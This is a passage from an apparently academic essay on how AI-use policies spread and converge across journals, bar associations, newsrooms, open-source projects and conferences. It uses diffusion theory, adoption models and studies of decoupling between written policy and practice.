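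It is also doubtful that this is isomorphism. DiMaggio and Powell wrote about separate organisations that come to look alike, but when Elsevier puts the same text on nine websites, only one organisation has acted. Their theory applies better to a learned society that owns its journal and hires a commercial publisher to produce it, since the society could keep its own rule but depends on the publisher's systems and sales staff. To measure coercive pressure, a survey would need to record who owns each journal and who decided its policy.

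Coercion in this sense cannot explain why the publishers agree with one another, because Elsevier has no power over Wiley or Springer Nature. DiMaggio and Powell also counted the expectations of the wider society as coercive, but that makes the category so broad that almost any shared rule would fall under it.

### Editors who belong to several associations

Editors' associations overlap, so normative pressure has obvious channels. The World Association of Medical Editors and *JAMA* both have seats on the ICMJE, and COPE's statement and *Science*'s revised rules referred to the positions of other bodies. An editor who belongs to two of these bodies can carry wording from one committee to another without any organisation pressing another to adopt it.

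COPE is a mixed case because it can expel members that breach its Core Practices, so a journal that copies its wording might share its view of good editing or might be protecting its membership. The ICMJE is a clearer case, because journals risk little by ignoring its Recommendations. The journals that claimed to follow them without doing so were using the ICMJE's name as a mark of good standing, much as Meyer and Rowan would have expected.

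The evidence that editors spread the wording is circumstantial. The associations' statements cite one another but do not identify who proposed which sentence. Most journals do not cite COPE. The neurology journals cited it more often than the endocrinology journals and also agreed more closely on AI authorship. This is consistent with the associations having influenced them, but a comparison of two fields cannot establish that.

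Professional training also makes organisations in a field more alike, and lawyers use it heavily. In October 2025 a law professor taught Mississippi's criminal defence lawyers about generative AI. The slides, *Ethical Use of Generative AI for Criminal Defense Lawyers* (Cooper, 2025), present the state bar's AI opinion and the American Bar Association's under one heading, with a single list of ethical issues for both. Lawyers who learn the two opinions together have little reason to ask how they differ or which came first.

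### A passage that Mississippi copied

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 came first, on 29 July 2024. Browning and Brescia reprint its text in *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*. The opinion applies the Model Rules to generative AI and creates no new duties. WashU Law lists its six headings as competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, candour toward courts, supervision and fees. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, but they don't have to become experts. They remain fully responsible for the work. The ABA committee thinks that lawyers may one day have to use such tools to do some tasks competently.

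Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants an AI tool to summarise many long contracts can test it on some of them first, and if the summaries are accurate, the lawyer does not necessarily have to read the rest. A tool built for legal work, or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's earlier experience with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on its results.

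The Mississippi Bar's *Ethics Opinion No. 267* (14 November 2024) answered four questions about generative AI. On verification, the committee wrote "We adopt the ABA Ethics Committee's analysis of this issue" and reproduced the passage word for word. The copy includes the ABA's misprint, in which a lawyer tests the tool by reading the documents and "comparing then to the summaries" instead of "them".

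Some lawyers think the passage is wrong. The National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) argues that earlier experience is a poor guide because vendors keep changing their models, interfaces and safeguards, so a tool that worked well last week may not do so today. It also argues that the guidance is inconsistent, because the ABA's own opinion calls AI tools "a rapidly moving target". It objects to Mississippi's advice to "trust but verify" on the grounds that lawyers should treat a tool's output as unverified until they have confirmed it independently. It criticises the contract example because the committee did not mention the stakes, whether the sample is representative or whether the tool might change between the test and the real work.

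Some arithmetic supports the critics. The ABA opinion cites a 2024 Stanford study that found that leading legal research tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. Suppose a tool gives a false answer 17 percent of the time and a lawyer would notice every one. The chance of ten correct answers in a row is 0.83^10, or about 16 percent, so roughly one lawyer in six would see no errors in ten answers from a tool that is wrong about one time in six. Newer tools may do better, but a lawyer's own experience would still be a weak way to find out.

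The contract example is easier to defend, because it involves a deliberate test. If a lawyer checks 50 summaries chosen at random and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 6 percent (at 95 percent confidence). That may be good enough for a first sorting of thousands of contracts, but not if one missed clause could sink a merger. Lawyers have long used software to sort litigation documents without reading every page.

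The Mississippi Bar's committee also reasoned that using a tool would be pointless if lawyers had to repeat all its work by other means. Defenders could add that the passage allows less checking without requiring it, and that the lawyer answers for any mistake. The strongest point in favour of the ABA's version is that its opinion treats candour toward courts as a separate duty, so a lawyer who files a brief must satisfy more than the passage on competence. Mississippi's committee answered only the four questions it had received, and none concerned candour. It therefore adopted the lenient passage without the section that would limit its use in court, where invented citations have caused the most trouble.

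When two opinions share a clause that careful committees might reject, that is better evidence of copying than when they share one that nearly every committee would adopt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 out of 100 committees working alone would tell lawyers to check what an AI tool produces, but only 20 would allow less checking for a familiar legal tool. Copying would raise the chance of a match from 95 percent to about 100 for the first clause, and from 20 percent to about 100 for the second. Scholars who compare medieval manuscripts likewise use shared mistakes to trace which scribe copied from which. A shared misprint is stronger evidence still, since two committees would hardly make the same one by chance.

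Mississippi's committee announced that it was copying the ABA. It is unclear whether its members did so because they were uncertain, as the mimetic account holds, or because the ABA had persuaded them. Their argument about pointless rechecking suggests that they had thought about the matter. But they also warned that the technology "is changing rapidly", and they did not explain how this fits with relying on past experience. They copied this tension from the ABA's opinion, along with the misprint. A normative explanation is also possible, since lawyers across the United States are used to treating the ABA's committee as an authority on professional ethics, and Mississippi's committee may have deferred to it for that reason alone.

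### State bars that chose differently

Influence also ran from the states to the national body. The Florida Bar's *Ethics Opinion 24-1* appeared on 19 January 2024, six months before the ABA's opinion. The ABA's committee cited Florida's opinion for the point that lawyers may not leave advising clients or negotiating their claims to an AI tool alone. Mississippi then repeated this in the ABA's words, so the point reached another state bar through the ABA.

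The state bars differ most on client data. According to Mondaq's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*, Florida recommends getting a client's informed consent before using a third-party AI program if that would disclose confidential information. California's state bar forbids lawyers from entering confidential information into a tool without adequate protections. Mississippi tells lawyers to read the tool's terms of use, leave out identifying details where possible and seek consent if a risk remains. A lawyer with clients in all three states would have to follow the strictest approach everywhere or handle client data differently in each state.

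Much of the similarity among the opinions comes from shared rules rather than imitation. Thompson Hine's *Most Recent ABA Opinion Provides Comprehensive Ethics Guidance on Generative AI Use* points out that the state opinions rely on nearly the same ethics rules as the ABA's. This was hard to avoid, since the states' own conduct rules draw on the ABA's model. Two committees that apply the same confidentiality rule to the same chatbot will raise the same concerns, even if neither has read the other's opinion. The differences over client data suggest that committees still had room to choose despite this common starting point, and that Mississippi's committee could have written its own passage on verification.

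### Fifty-two newsroom policies

News organisations provide the broadest test, because they work in many countries and answer to no common regulator. Becker, Simon and Crum (2023), in *Policies in Parallel*, used DiMaggio and Powell's theory to explain why newsrooms' AI guidelines look alike. They chose leading outlets in twelve countries, mostly by audience, added some that local experts recommended, and emailed 207 organisations. They obtained 52 guidelines. Seven organisations were still writing theirs, ten had one but would not share it, eleven had none, and 127 did not reply.

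The researchers read each document and coded it for features such as permitted uses and human supervision.

| Feature | Guidelines that include it, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Openness about the use of AI | 47 |
| Permitted uses | 45 |
| Human supervision in some form | 44 |
| Prohibited uses | 35 |
| A statement that the guidelines will change | 33 |
| Data privacy | 28 |
| Protection of sources | 28 |
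| Bias in algorithms | 19 |
| Dependence on technology companies | 5 |
| A way to enforce the guidelines | 4 |

The newsrooms agreed most on transparency and human supervision, much as the journals agreed on disclosure and human accountability. The newsrooms' agreement is loose, however. Of the 47 guidelines that call for transparency, 39 do not specify how to tell the audience, so a reporter would not know whether to put a note in the byline or at the end of the article. Most of the guidelines require a person to supervise AI-produced text at all times, but 38 of the 52 have no provision for supervising the algorithms themselves. The researchers describe the great majority as "essentially toothless" on enforcement.

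Funding seemed to matter. Thirty of the 39 privately funded organisations listed both permitted and prohibited uses of AI, compared with four of the 13 publicly funded ones. Earlier research on other newsroom guidelines had instead found stricter ethical rules at publicly funded broadcasters. Commercial outlets also wrote more about the pitfalls of AI, which may reflect their fear of legal liability. They were somewhat more permissive, especially the news agencies, which had used automation for longer. Public broadcasters paid more attention to human control of algorithms.

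The guidelines also differed by country. Outlets in Belgium and Finland more often allowed AI at every stage, from gathering news to distributing it. Scandinavian guidelines put more emphasis on protecting sources, while those in Canada, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom put more on transparency and supervision. These comparisons are tentative because the sample includes eleven German guidelines but only two from Canada and one each from Brazil and India.

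No guideline asked for the audience's views on AI or addressed its environmental impact, the labour that goes into training it or its use to monitor staff. Only five mentioned the risk of depending on technology companies, although these companies supply the tools and compete with publishers for readers and advertising. Shared omissions also make the guidelines alike. By the measure of agreement used above for journals, two newsrooms drawn at random match on transparency about 83 percent of the time, because 47 include it, and equally often on dependence, because 47 leave it out. Outlets might have copied each other's omissions, or they might all have been thinking about the same embarrassing errors. A later research review, CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, still finds that policies emphasise transparency, supervision and verification and are poorly equipped to deal with bias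 in third-party tools.

### What the wording of the guidelines reveals

Becker and colleagues also compared the texts directly. They broke each one into sequences of five consecutive words, after removing common words such as "the", and calculated a cosine distance for every pair. If each sequence occurs only once in a text, the formula is simple:

distance = 1 − (shared sequences) ÷ √(sequences in text A × sequences in text B)

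A distance of 0 means that two texts have the same sequences, and 1 means that they share none. If a short guideline has 100 sequences, a long one has 400 and they share 40, the distance is 1 − 40/√(100 × 400), or 0.8. The square root keeps a document from looking similar to everything merely because it is long.

The AI guidelines were less alike than ordinary editorial guidelines. The most common distances between texts were above 0.6 for the AI guidelines and between 0.4 and 0.6 for a comparison group of ten general editorial codes. Becker and colleagues conclude that organisations had only begun to borrow one another's wording, since editorial codes have had decades to converge. They also found a large cluster of similar texts centred on two early guidelines, from the BBC and the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk, as one would expect if others had copied them. But texts also clustered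 by language, and the researchers had machine-translated 31 of the 52, so some of the shared phrasing may come from the translation software.

The researchers offer several explanations for the similarity. Newsrooms did not know where AI was heading, so they looked to respected organisations such as the BBC (mimetic pressure). Journalists who work on AI form a small international community that meets through programmes such as the London School of Economics' JournalismAI (normative pressure). The researchers also describe AI as a coercive force because it affects every newsroom in similar ways. This stretches the term, since in DiMaggio and Powell's account coercion comes from organisations or from society's expectations. A technology that confronts everyone with the same problem is closer to a common shock.

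Becker and colleagues consider the possibility that newsrooms wrote similar guidelines because they started from similar knowledge and concerns, but reject it as "considerably less elegant" than the idea that they modelled their policies on one another. It is hard to see why. ChatGPT invented facts for every newsroom that tried it, and journalists already had a duty to check facts before publishing. An editor could have arrived at a rule on human supervision from there without reading the BBC's. Of the 33 guidelines with a known date, 29 came out between January and July 2023, which fits imitation and a shared reaction to ChatGPT equally well. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove what caused the similarity. Strictly speaking, they did not observe convergence, because they studied the guidelines at only one point in time.

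### The organisations that did not answer

Because 127 of the 207 organisations were silent, there is no useful estimate of how many newsrooms had rules. Sixty-two are known to have had a guideline, including ten that would not share it. The share is therefore between 30 percent, if none of the silent organisations had one, and 91 percent, if all of them did. Among the 80 organisations whose position is known, it is 78 percent, but that is probably too high, since a newsroom could enter the sample without answering an email only if it had a guideline on its website.

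The sample may also make newsrooms look more alike than they are, because a guideline written for the public is more likely to include what the public expects to see, such as a promise of transparency. The researchers found 33 of the 52 guidelines online, got only eight from the organisations themselves, and got the other eleven from other sources. Some organisations kept theirs private because they did not want to help competitors or look amateurish. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Policies in parallel* (2025), describes its sample as mainly from Western Europe and North America. de-Lima-Santos, Yeung and Dodds (2024), who examined another set of media guidelines with a similar Western tilt, worry that newsrooms elsewhere will adopt rules from countries whose circumstances they do not share.

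Even a complete set of guidelines would not show which pressure made them alike, because all three can lead to the same sentence about human supervision. The pressures should, however, leave different traces in how the rules changed over time. A coerced rule should change when the owner changes. A rule that spreads through a profession should follow its members' affiliations and careers, and an imitated rule should appear after its model and sometimes repeat its mistakes. Finding these traces requires adoption dates, drafts and interviews with the people who wrote the rules. Statistical tests of influence also require data on organisations that never adopted a rule. In the newsroom study, most of those organisations, if they exist, are among the 127 that did not reply.

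## Copying, learning or reacting to the same event

Political scientists have the kind of records that the newsroom study lacked. Governments date and publish their laws, so a researcher can see which city acted first and which never acted. Since the 1960s scholars have used such records to study policy diffusion, in which one organisation's choice of a policy changes the chance that others adopt it. A series of adoptions is not enough to show diffusion, because governments can adopt the same policy one after another even when each decides entirely on its own (Braun and Gilardi 2006).

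### Four ways a policy can spread

Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett (2007), in *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies*, sorted research on how policies spread between countries into four theories. Under coercion, a powerful state or a lender threatens sanctions or promises aid to make a government adopt a policy. Under competition, a government matches its rivals' policies for fear of losing trade or investment to them. Under learning, officials judge a policy by how it worked at home or elsewhere. Under the fourth, usually called emulation or imitation, governments conform to what experts and international organisations define as respectable. These mechanisms overlap with the coercive, mimetic and normative pressures of organisational sociology, but mimetic pressure can mean either learning or emulation.

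Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tested all four on the spread of smoking restrictions across the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They followed each city year by year until it passed a restriction on smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants or young people's access to tobacco. They estimated how much each mechanism changed a city's odds of acting in a given year.

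| Mechanism | How they measured it | Effect on a city's odds, tested alone | Possible counterpart for a journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population already under such a restriction | 49% higher for each extra 10 points | Rules at other journals that have had time to work |
| Competition | Population of nearby cities without the restriction, relative to the city's own | 14% lower with three such neighbours of equal size | Rival journals that accept what this one refuses |
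| Emulation | Whether the nearest bigger city has the restriction | About three times as high | A more prestigious journal with a rule |
| Coercion | A state law, or a state law that forbids local ones | 26% lower, or 94% lower | A publisher that sets one policy for all its titles |

Competition can discourage journals from adopting strict AI rules, because a strict journal may lose authors to a more lenient one. It can also encourage journals to adopt the same rules. Shipan and Volden expect governments to match their neighbours when uniformity is useful in itself, as with infrastructure, and uniform AI rules would spare authors some work when they resubmit a rejected paper elsewhere.

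### Results or reputation

Shipan and Volden distinguish learning, in which policymakers look at a policy and its consequences, from emulation, in which they look at who adopted it. In their example, a child who avoids a hot stove after seeing someone get burned has learned something, but a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating. Similarly, an editor who adopts a disclosure rule because it exposed invented references at another journal is learning, while one who adopts it because *JAMA* has one is emulating, even though both journals may end up with the same sentence in their instructions to authors.

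Copying and learning are hard to separate statistically. When Shipan and Volden put all four mechanisms into one model, a bigger neighbour's law multiplied the odds of adoption by about 1.6, down from three, mainly because some of the apparent copying was learning from cities across the state. When they measured the mechanisms with a two-year delay, the multiplier fell to about 1.3, while learning and competition lost less than a quarter of their strength. They had expected copying to be quick and short-lived, since a council that only wants to resemble its neighbour has no reason to wait for results.

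Shipan and Volden measure learning indirectly, however, by the share of people already under a restriction. That share shows that councils had an opportunity to learn, but councils that simply copied others would produce the same pattern. Shipan and Volden defend the measure on the grounds that smoking restrictions proved effective and cities rarely repealed them. AI policies have no such record, so a similar measure for journals would be much harder to interpret.

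The publishers that wrote the earliest AI policies could not have learned from one another's results. *Science*, Springer Nature and Elsevier announced their rules in the same week of January 2023, when nobody could know how any of them would work. Results are still scarce. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records and found far better evidence on the rules that institutions adopted than on how people adapted to them. Governments often lack this kind of information too. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons, summarizing a set of studies on the spread of economic policies, found strong support for competition and emulation as explanations, but concluded that fully rational learning requires too much information and inference to happen in practice.

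### Separate answers to one question

Even if editors had no results to learn from, they may have reached the same position without copying one another. A common shock, an event that affects many organisations at once, can lead them to act alike independently. ChatGPT's release made editors decide whether a chatbot could be an author. If nearly all of them would have said no on their own, their agreement is not evidence of diffusion.

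In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs across some 350 societies. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of the societies were independent cases, which the comparison required, since they might have borrowed a custom or inherited it from a common source. Scholars now use the term Galton's problem for the difficulty of telling whether similar practices arose separately or spread from one group to another. Researchers who study how practices spread have the opposite worry, that cases which seem connected may be independent.

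Reactions to the same event can easily be mistaken for copying, as a famous study of doctors shows. In *Medical Innovation*, Coleman, Katz and Menzel traced how American doctors began to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline and concluded that the doctors influenced one another. In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) reanalyzed the data, adding the drug's advertising. Once they accounted for this sales campaign, which all the doctors had faced, the effect of colleagues disappeared.

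Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) raised a similar doubt about governments. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* uses a mathematical model to compare governments that learn only from their own experience with governments that also learn from each other's. In both cases, governments don't know at first how well a policy will work. The two groups behave so similarly that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently. Publishers could produce the same pattern. If two of them independently ban AI-written text, find the ban unworkable and switch to disclosure a few months apart, the second to switch will seem to have followed the first.

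Chigwada and Ngulube found that all four publishers they studied ban AI authors, and they attribute this to the influence of COPE, the ICMJE, WAME and STM, a publishers' association. Galton would have questioned that inference. The study collected the policies only once, in late 2025, and based its coding categories on those associations' texts, so its method could show that the publishers agreed with the associations, but not why. The bans could also have come from an older common source, the ICMJE's authorship criteria, which any editor could have applied to a chatbot without consulting anyone.

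### An adoption model with two numbers

A simple model makes the alternatives easier to compare:

F(t+1) = F(t) + (p + qF(t))(1 − F(t))

F(t) is the share of journals that have a policy by month t. Each journal without a policy adopts one in the next month with probability p + qF(t). The term p is the outside push, which stays the same whatever other journals do, and qF(t) is the influence of earlier adopters, which grows as more journals adopt. Marketing researchers call this the Bass model and use it to describe sales of new products. According to *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, p averages between 0.0007 and 0.03 and q between 0.38 and 0.53. These values are usually per year rather than per month.

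If 100 journals have p = 0.10 and q = 0, a tenth of those without a policy adopt one each month: 10 in the first month, 9 in the second and 8.1 in the third. If p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, only one journal adopts in the first month. In the second month, each of the other 99 has a chance of 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.015, so about 1.5 more adopt. By month 9, half the journals have a policy. Each of the rest then has a chance of 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.26, and 13 of them adopt in month 10.

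| Month | New adopters, p = 0.10, q = 0 | Total | New adopters, p = 0.01, q = 0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 19 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 27 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 34 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 41 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 47 | 6.3 | 19 |
| 7 | 5.3 | 52 | 8.4 | 27 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 57 | 10.6 | 38 |
| 9 | 4.3 | 61 | 12.4 | 50 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 65 | 13.0 | 63 |
| 11 | 3.5 | 69 | 12.0 | 75 |
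| 12 | 3.1 | 72 | 9.6 | 85 |

With outside push alone, adoption is fastest at the start and then slows. With influence, it starts slowly, speeds up and levels off as journals run out, forming an S-shaped curve. An S doesn't prove influence, though, because the model assumes that p never changes. Editors could ignore each other completely while p rises because more AI-written manuscripts arrive every month. If p is 1 percent in the first month, 1.5 percent in the second and so on up to 26 percent in the tenth, the totals will match the influence column exactly. The same S also appears if every journal starts drafting on the day ChatGPT comes out and two thirds of them take between seven and twelve months, while the others are faster or slower.

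An adoption curve that isn't S-shaped does not rule out influence either. If most of the 100 journals copied COPE's statement in the first months after it appeared, the model would count this as outside influence, because COPE is not one of the journals. A high p can therefore mean that journals reacted separately to ChatGPT or that they all deferred to the same authority.

We cannot distinguish these cases using the existing counts. In He and Bu's sample, the share of journals with a policy rose from about 70 to 85 percent in the nine months to October 2025. The model reproduces this rise either with p = 0.074 and no influence, or with q of about 0.1 and no outside push. Publisher-wide policies also distort the curve. *Policies on artificial intelligence chatbots among academic publishers* summarises a survey by Lund and Naheem, which found AI policies at 176 of 300 top journals in late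 spring 2023, most of them supplied by publishers. If a publisher owns 20 of the 100 journals, its decision adds 20 adopters in one month, which could look like a burst of imitation.

### Early and late adopters

Who adopts a practice can be more informative than how many adopt it. In a 1983 study, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker examined civil service reform, through which American cities began to hire officials on merit instead of political loyalty. Cities adopted the reform quickly where their state required it and gradually elsewhere. Before 1915, a city's characteristics predicted whether it would adopt voluntarily, which suggests that early adopters were solving problems of their own. Those characteristics later stopped predicting adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that merit hiring had by then become the accepted way to run a city, so councils adopted it for legitimacy.

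However, Ruhil (2003), in *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, analysed 252 cities between 1900 and 1940 and found that local and state conditions, such as a city's size, its share of foreign-born residents and its system of elections, largely determined when and where reform happened. Much of that period falls after 1915, when, on this account, legitimacy should have become the main driver. Also, if the cities with the greatest need adopt first, the remaining ones are more alike, so their characteristics will predict adoption less well even if legitimacy plays no part.

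If AI policies spread the way civil service reform did in Tolbert and Zucker's study, the earliest adopters were probably organisations that had already had trouble with chatbots. Elsevier fits, since one of its journals credited ChatGPT as a coauthor the same month the company announced its rule. Late adopters probably have little in common except that their peers already had a policy. Their rules probably also cover problems they do not have, such as AI-altered radiology scans at a journal that never publishes any. Journals that inherit a publisher's policy are like the cities whose states required civil service reform.

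Researchers have not tested these predictions. Kirby and colleagues' neurology survey found no link between journal rank and AI policy, which fits the late stage, but nearly all of the journals had a policy, so there was little variation to explain. The early stage may also have been very short. Civil service reform spread over decades, whereas COPE published its position less than three months after ChatGPT's release. Any journal that waited until spring could adopt a rule COPE had already approved.

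### Data that could decide

Learning, emulation and separate reactions should leave different evidence behind.

| Evidence | Learning from others | Emulation | Separate reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Journals adopt after news of how a rule worked | Journals adopt soon after a prestigious body does | Journals adopt when AI causes them trouble |
| Wording | The useful clauses recur, perhaps rewritten | Whole passages recur, mistakes included | Similar ideas appear in different words |
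| Ties between editors | Matter when they carry news of results | Matter most when they lead to prestigious journals | Make no difference between journals with similar problems |
| A rule fails elsewhere | Journals change theirs | Journals wait for the prestigious body to change | Journals wait for trouble of their own |

The best dates for AI rules come from open-source software, where projects keep their rules in files with a complete history of changes. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, tracked 92 files devoted to AI rules for contributors. Eight dated from 2025 and 84 from 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Hora and colleagues link the new rules to coding agents, which can write and submit software with little human help and have flooded volunteer maintainers with poor contributions. Journals had dealt with chatbots listed as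 authors within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Each field seems to have written rules when AI began to cause trouble there, which supports the view that timing differed between fields because each reacted separately. However, some projects may have had earlier AI rules in their general guidelines, whose history Hora and colleagues did not trace.

The projects also agree on different things from the journals. Hora and colleagues classified 281 policies and found that 83.3 percent permit or encourage AI in code contributions, 14.9 percent forbid it and the rest do not address it. That gives about 0.72 on the measure of agreement used for journals. On disclosure, 48.8 percent require it, 4.6 percent state that it is unnecessary and the rest do not mention it, which gives about 0.46, compared with 0.89 and 0.98 in the two medical fields. Some projects ask for a line in the change record naming the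 AI that assisted, while others forbid the coauthor line that some coding agents add by default. If the technology alone determined the norms, both fields should have converged on disclosure. The journals' near-unanimity is therefore probably due in part to publishing's customs and associations, although software also differs from a paper in that maintainers can test it.

Half of the 92 files have changed since they were created, some to tighten quality controls or clarify what contributors must disclose. Maintainers may have learned from their own experience, as in Volden and colleagues' first version. None of Hora and colleagues' four research questions is about whether one project influenced another, but someone could test this with their dated texts.

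Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, come closer to observing influence directly. They examined 65 leading computer science conferences and found AI disclosure policies at 35. Of these, 29 borrow closely from a professional society, and 21 link to, mention or quote the policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). These conferences clearly did not write their rules in isolation, but many are affiliated with the societies they cite, so they resemble journals that adopt their publisher's policy.

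Mohapatra and Pruthi used archived web pages to track the societies' own policies over time. The four major societies had each made between one and four changes since early 2023, all minor, even though AI tools had improved enormously. One would expect more change if the societies were learning from results. Mohapatra and Pruthi did not date the conferences' adoptions, so their data can't be used to tell whether conferences followed one another. An earlier study they cite, by Nahar and colleagues (2025), tracked conference policies from 2023 to 2025 and found that their number grew and that they varied in strictness and sanctions.

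Shared mistakes, such as the misprint in Mississippi's ethics opinion, can help show copying where dates are missing, but only if the mistakes are unusual. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) finds some of the same technical errors in selected policies from major publishers and psychology associations. The policies often assume that the provider can see anything a user enters into any AI system, although systems differ in what they store and reuse. Publishers could have copied this error from each other, but many people outside publishing believe it too.

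*Policy Diffusion: The Issue-Definition Stage* shows how to study wording and ties together. It compares how people in American states described smoking restrictions with how common the restrictions already were in each state's diffusion network, the set of states likely to influence it. Some of the descriptions depended on earlier adoptions in the network, even after controls for other factors. A similar study of journals would need dated policies, a list of the committees each editor sits on, and a record of what happened after each rule took effect. None of the studies of AI policies described here has all three.

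### Why *Science* changed its mind

*Science* is the best candidate for learning among the journals, because it publicly reversed its near-ban on AI-written text in November 2023. Its editors had been waiting to see which uses scientists would accept, but they did not mention evidence that disclosure had prevented errors at other journals. Shipan and Volden would still count this as learning, since their definition includes the politics of a policy as well as its effects.

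Other explanations fit too. The editors also pointed to changes at other organisations, which is consistent with emulation. *Science* may have been responding to competition from *Nature*, which seeks the same papers and let authors polish drafts with ChatGPT without special permission. The editors could also have concluded from ten months under their own rule that it was impractical.

A journal that moves away from the majority is more informative than one that joins it, because emulation cannot easily explain the move. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* did so with its strict policy of October 2026, but its editors defended the policy with arguments about the purpose of philosophy, not with results. The JAMA Network's new prohibitions on some uses of AI are more promising evidence of learning. If its editors imposed these limits because of what authors had submitted, they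 learned from their own experience. To show that journals learn from one another, a researcher would have to find editors elsewhere who tightened their rules because of what happened at JAMA.

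## When written rules change conduct and when they do not

Whether an editor copies a disclosure rule from COPE or arrives at it alone, the editor still has to get authors to follow it. The oldest AI rules date from January 2023, so the record of whether people follow them is short. Researchers have had longer to study older voluntary standards, such as those written by chemical companies, nuclear plant operators and medical editors, and have compared them with what people did.

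### Policy without practice, practice without purpose

Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to decouple formal policy from daily practice because the formal structure that society regards as proper often gets in the way of the work. Managers could reject that structure, follow it strictly, admit that it does not fit or promise reform, but each choice would reduce either efficiency or outside support. It is easier to keep the structure and let daily work depart from it, which managers do by leaving decisions to professionals, setting vague goals and avoiding figures on results. Hospitals, in their account, commit to treating patients and try to ignore information about cure rates. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. Staff who believe in the organisation often make things work informally, and relying on their good faith may be the most reasonable approach when the official rules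 fit the work badly.

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that scholars had concentrated only on policy–practice decoupling, in which an organisation has a rule and does not follow it. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation follows the rule, but the practice does little for the goal. They consider this second kind more common and more serious, because organisations now face growing pressure to do what they promise. When nobody can tell whether a practice serves its goal, organisations add internal structures to monitor it, keep reforming themselves and often divert resources from their main work.

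Share buybacks are an example of a policy that companies can adopt without carrying it out. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations were under pressure to show that they kept their managers in check, and some responded by announcing plans to buy back their own shares. Westphal and Zajac followed these plans over six years in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*. Some companies carried out their plans, while others largely did not.

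Charities provide examples of both kinds. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen non-profit organisations around San Francisco and asked whether they produced a strategic plan. Ninety-three had one or were writing their first. The documents the leaders called strategic plans varied widely, and so did their use, which a survey of adoption would miss. Some organisations lacked the will or the skills to act on their plan. Others made planning a routine but struggled to connect it to the charity's purpose.

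For an AI disclosure rule, policy–practice decoupling is a gap between adoption and compliance, and means–ends decoupling is a gap between compliance and effect.

### How a visible form becomes proof

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman found a related pattern in employment law. The Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Organizations and Law*, by Talking About Organizations, explains in its summary of her 1992 article that the Act does not clearly define discrimination. Employers had to decide for themselves what the word meant and how to measure their compliance. Many introduced visible measures such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. Compliance is symbolic when an employer adopts such measures to appear legitimate but changes its conduct little, as when a company opens a grievance office but keeps promoting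 the same kinds of people.

Such procedures can also change what the law means in practice. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues describe how employers first came to regard them as signs of compliance, and how this view then influenced judges. They call this legal endogeneity, because the organisations a law regulates help define what counts as obeying it. Something similar could happen with bar opinions that ask lawyers for an appropriate level of checking. If most firms respond with a written AI policy, a disciplinary panel may come to treat the policy as evidence of care, even if no one in the firm reads it.

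Symbolic compliance is one reason for decoupling, but there are others. Suppose a journal requires authors to declare AI use, and many who used a chatbot declare nothing. If the editors look for breaches and reject the papers they catch, those authors are breaking a rule. If the editors know that hardly anyone complies and keep the policy on the website because every journal has one, the policy is decoupled. If they check every paper with a detection tool that does not work, they are trying to enforce the policy and failing. A count of papers with undeclared AI use would not distinguish the three cases.

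Motives are hard to establish even with inside access. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordinating across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. Bromley, Hwang and Powell include lack of capacity as well as lack of will among the causes of policy–practice decoupling, so their definition covers some honest failures. An organisation's response after it learns of the gap is usually better evidence of its intentions than the gap itself.

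### Reading a code of ethics

Publishing a code is the least a professional body can do to influence its members' conduct. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether a code changes decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios, each requiring an ethical decision at work. They explicitly told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the computing society whose AI policy many conferences now borrow. These participants' decisions did not differ observably from those of the control group.

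The experiment could have missed a small effect. If the 168 people split evenly into two groups, the margin of error on a single yes-or-no question would be about 15 percentage points, although combining the scenarios would narrow it. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and participants had no boss, deadline or colleague to consider. A code may help in ways that such a test cannot detect, such as by giving engineers something to cite when they refuse an order, or by giving a society grounds to expel a member. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that reading a code is enough to change conduct.

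### Responsible Care

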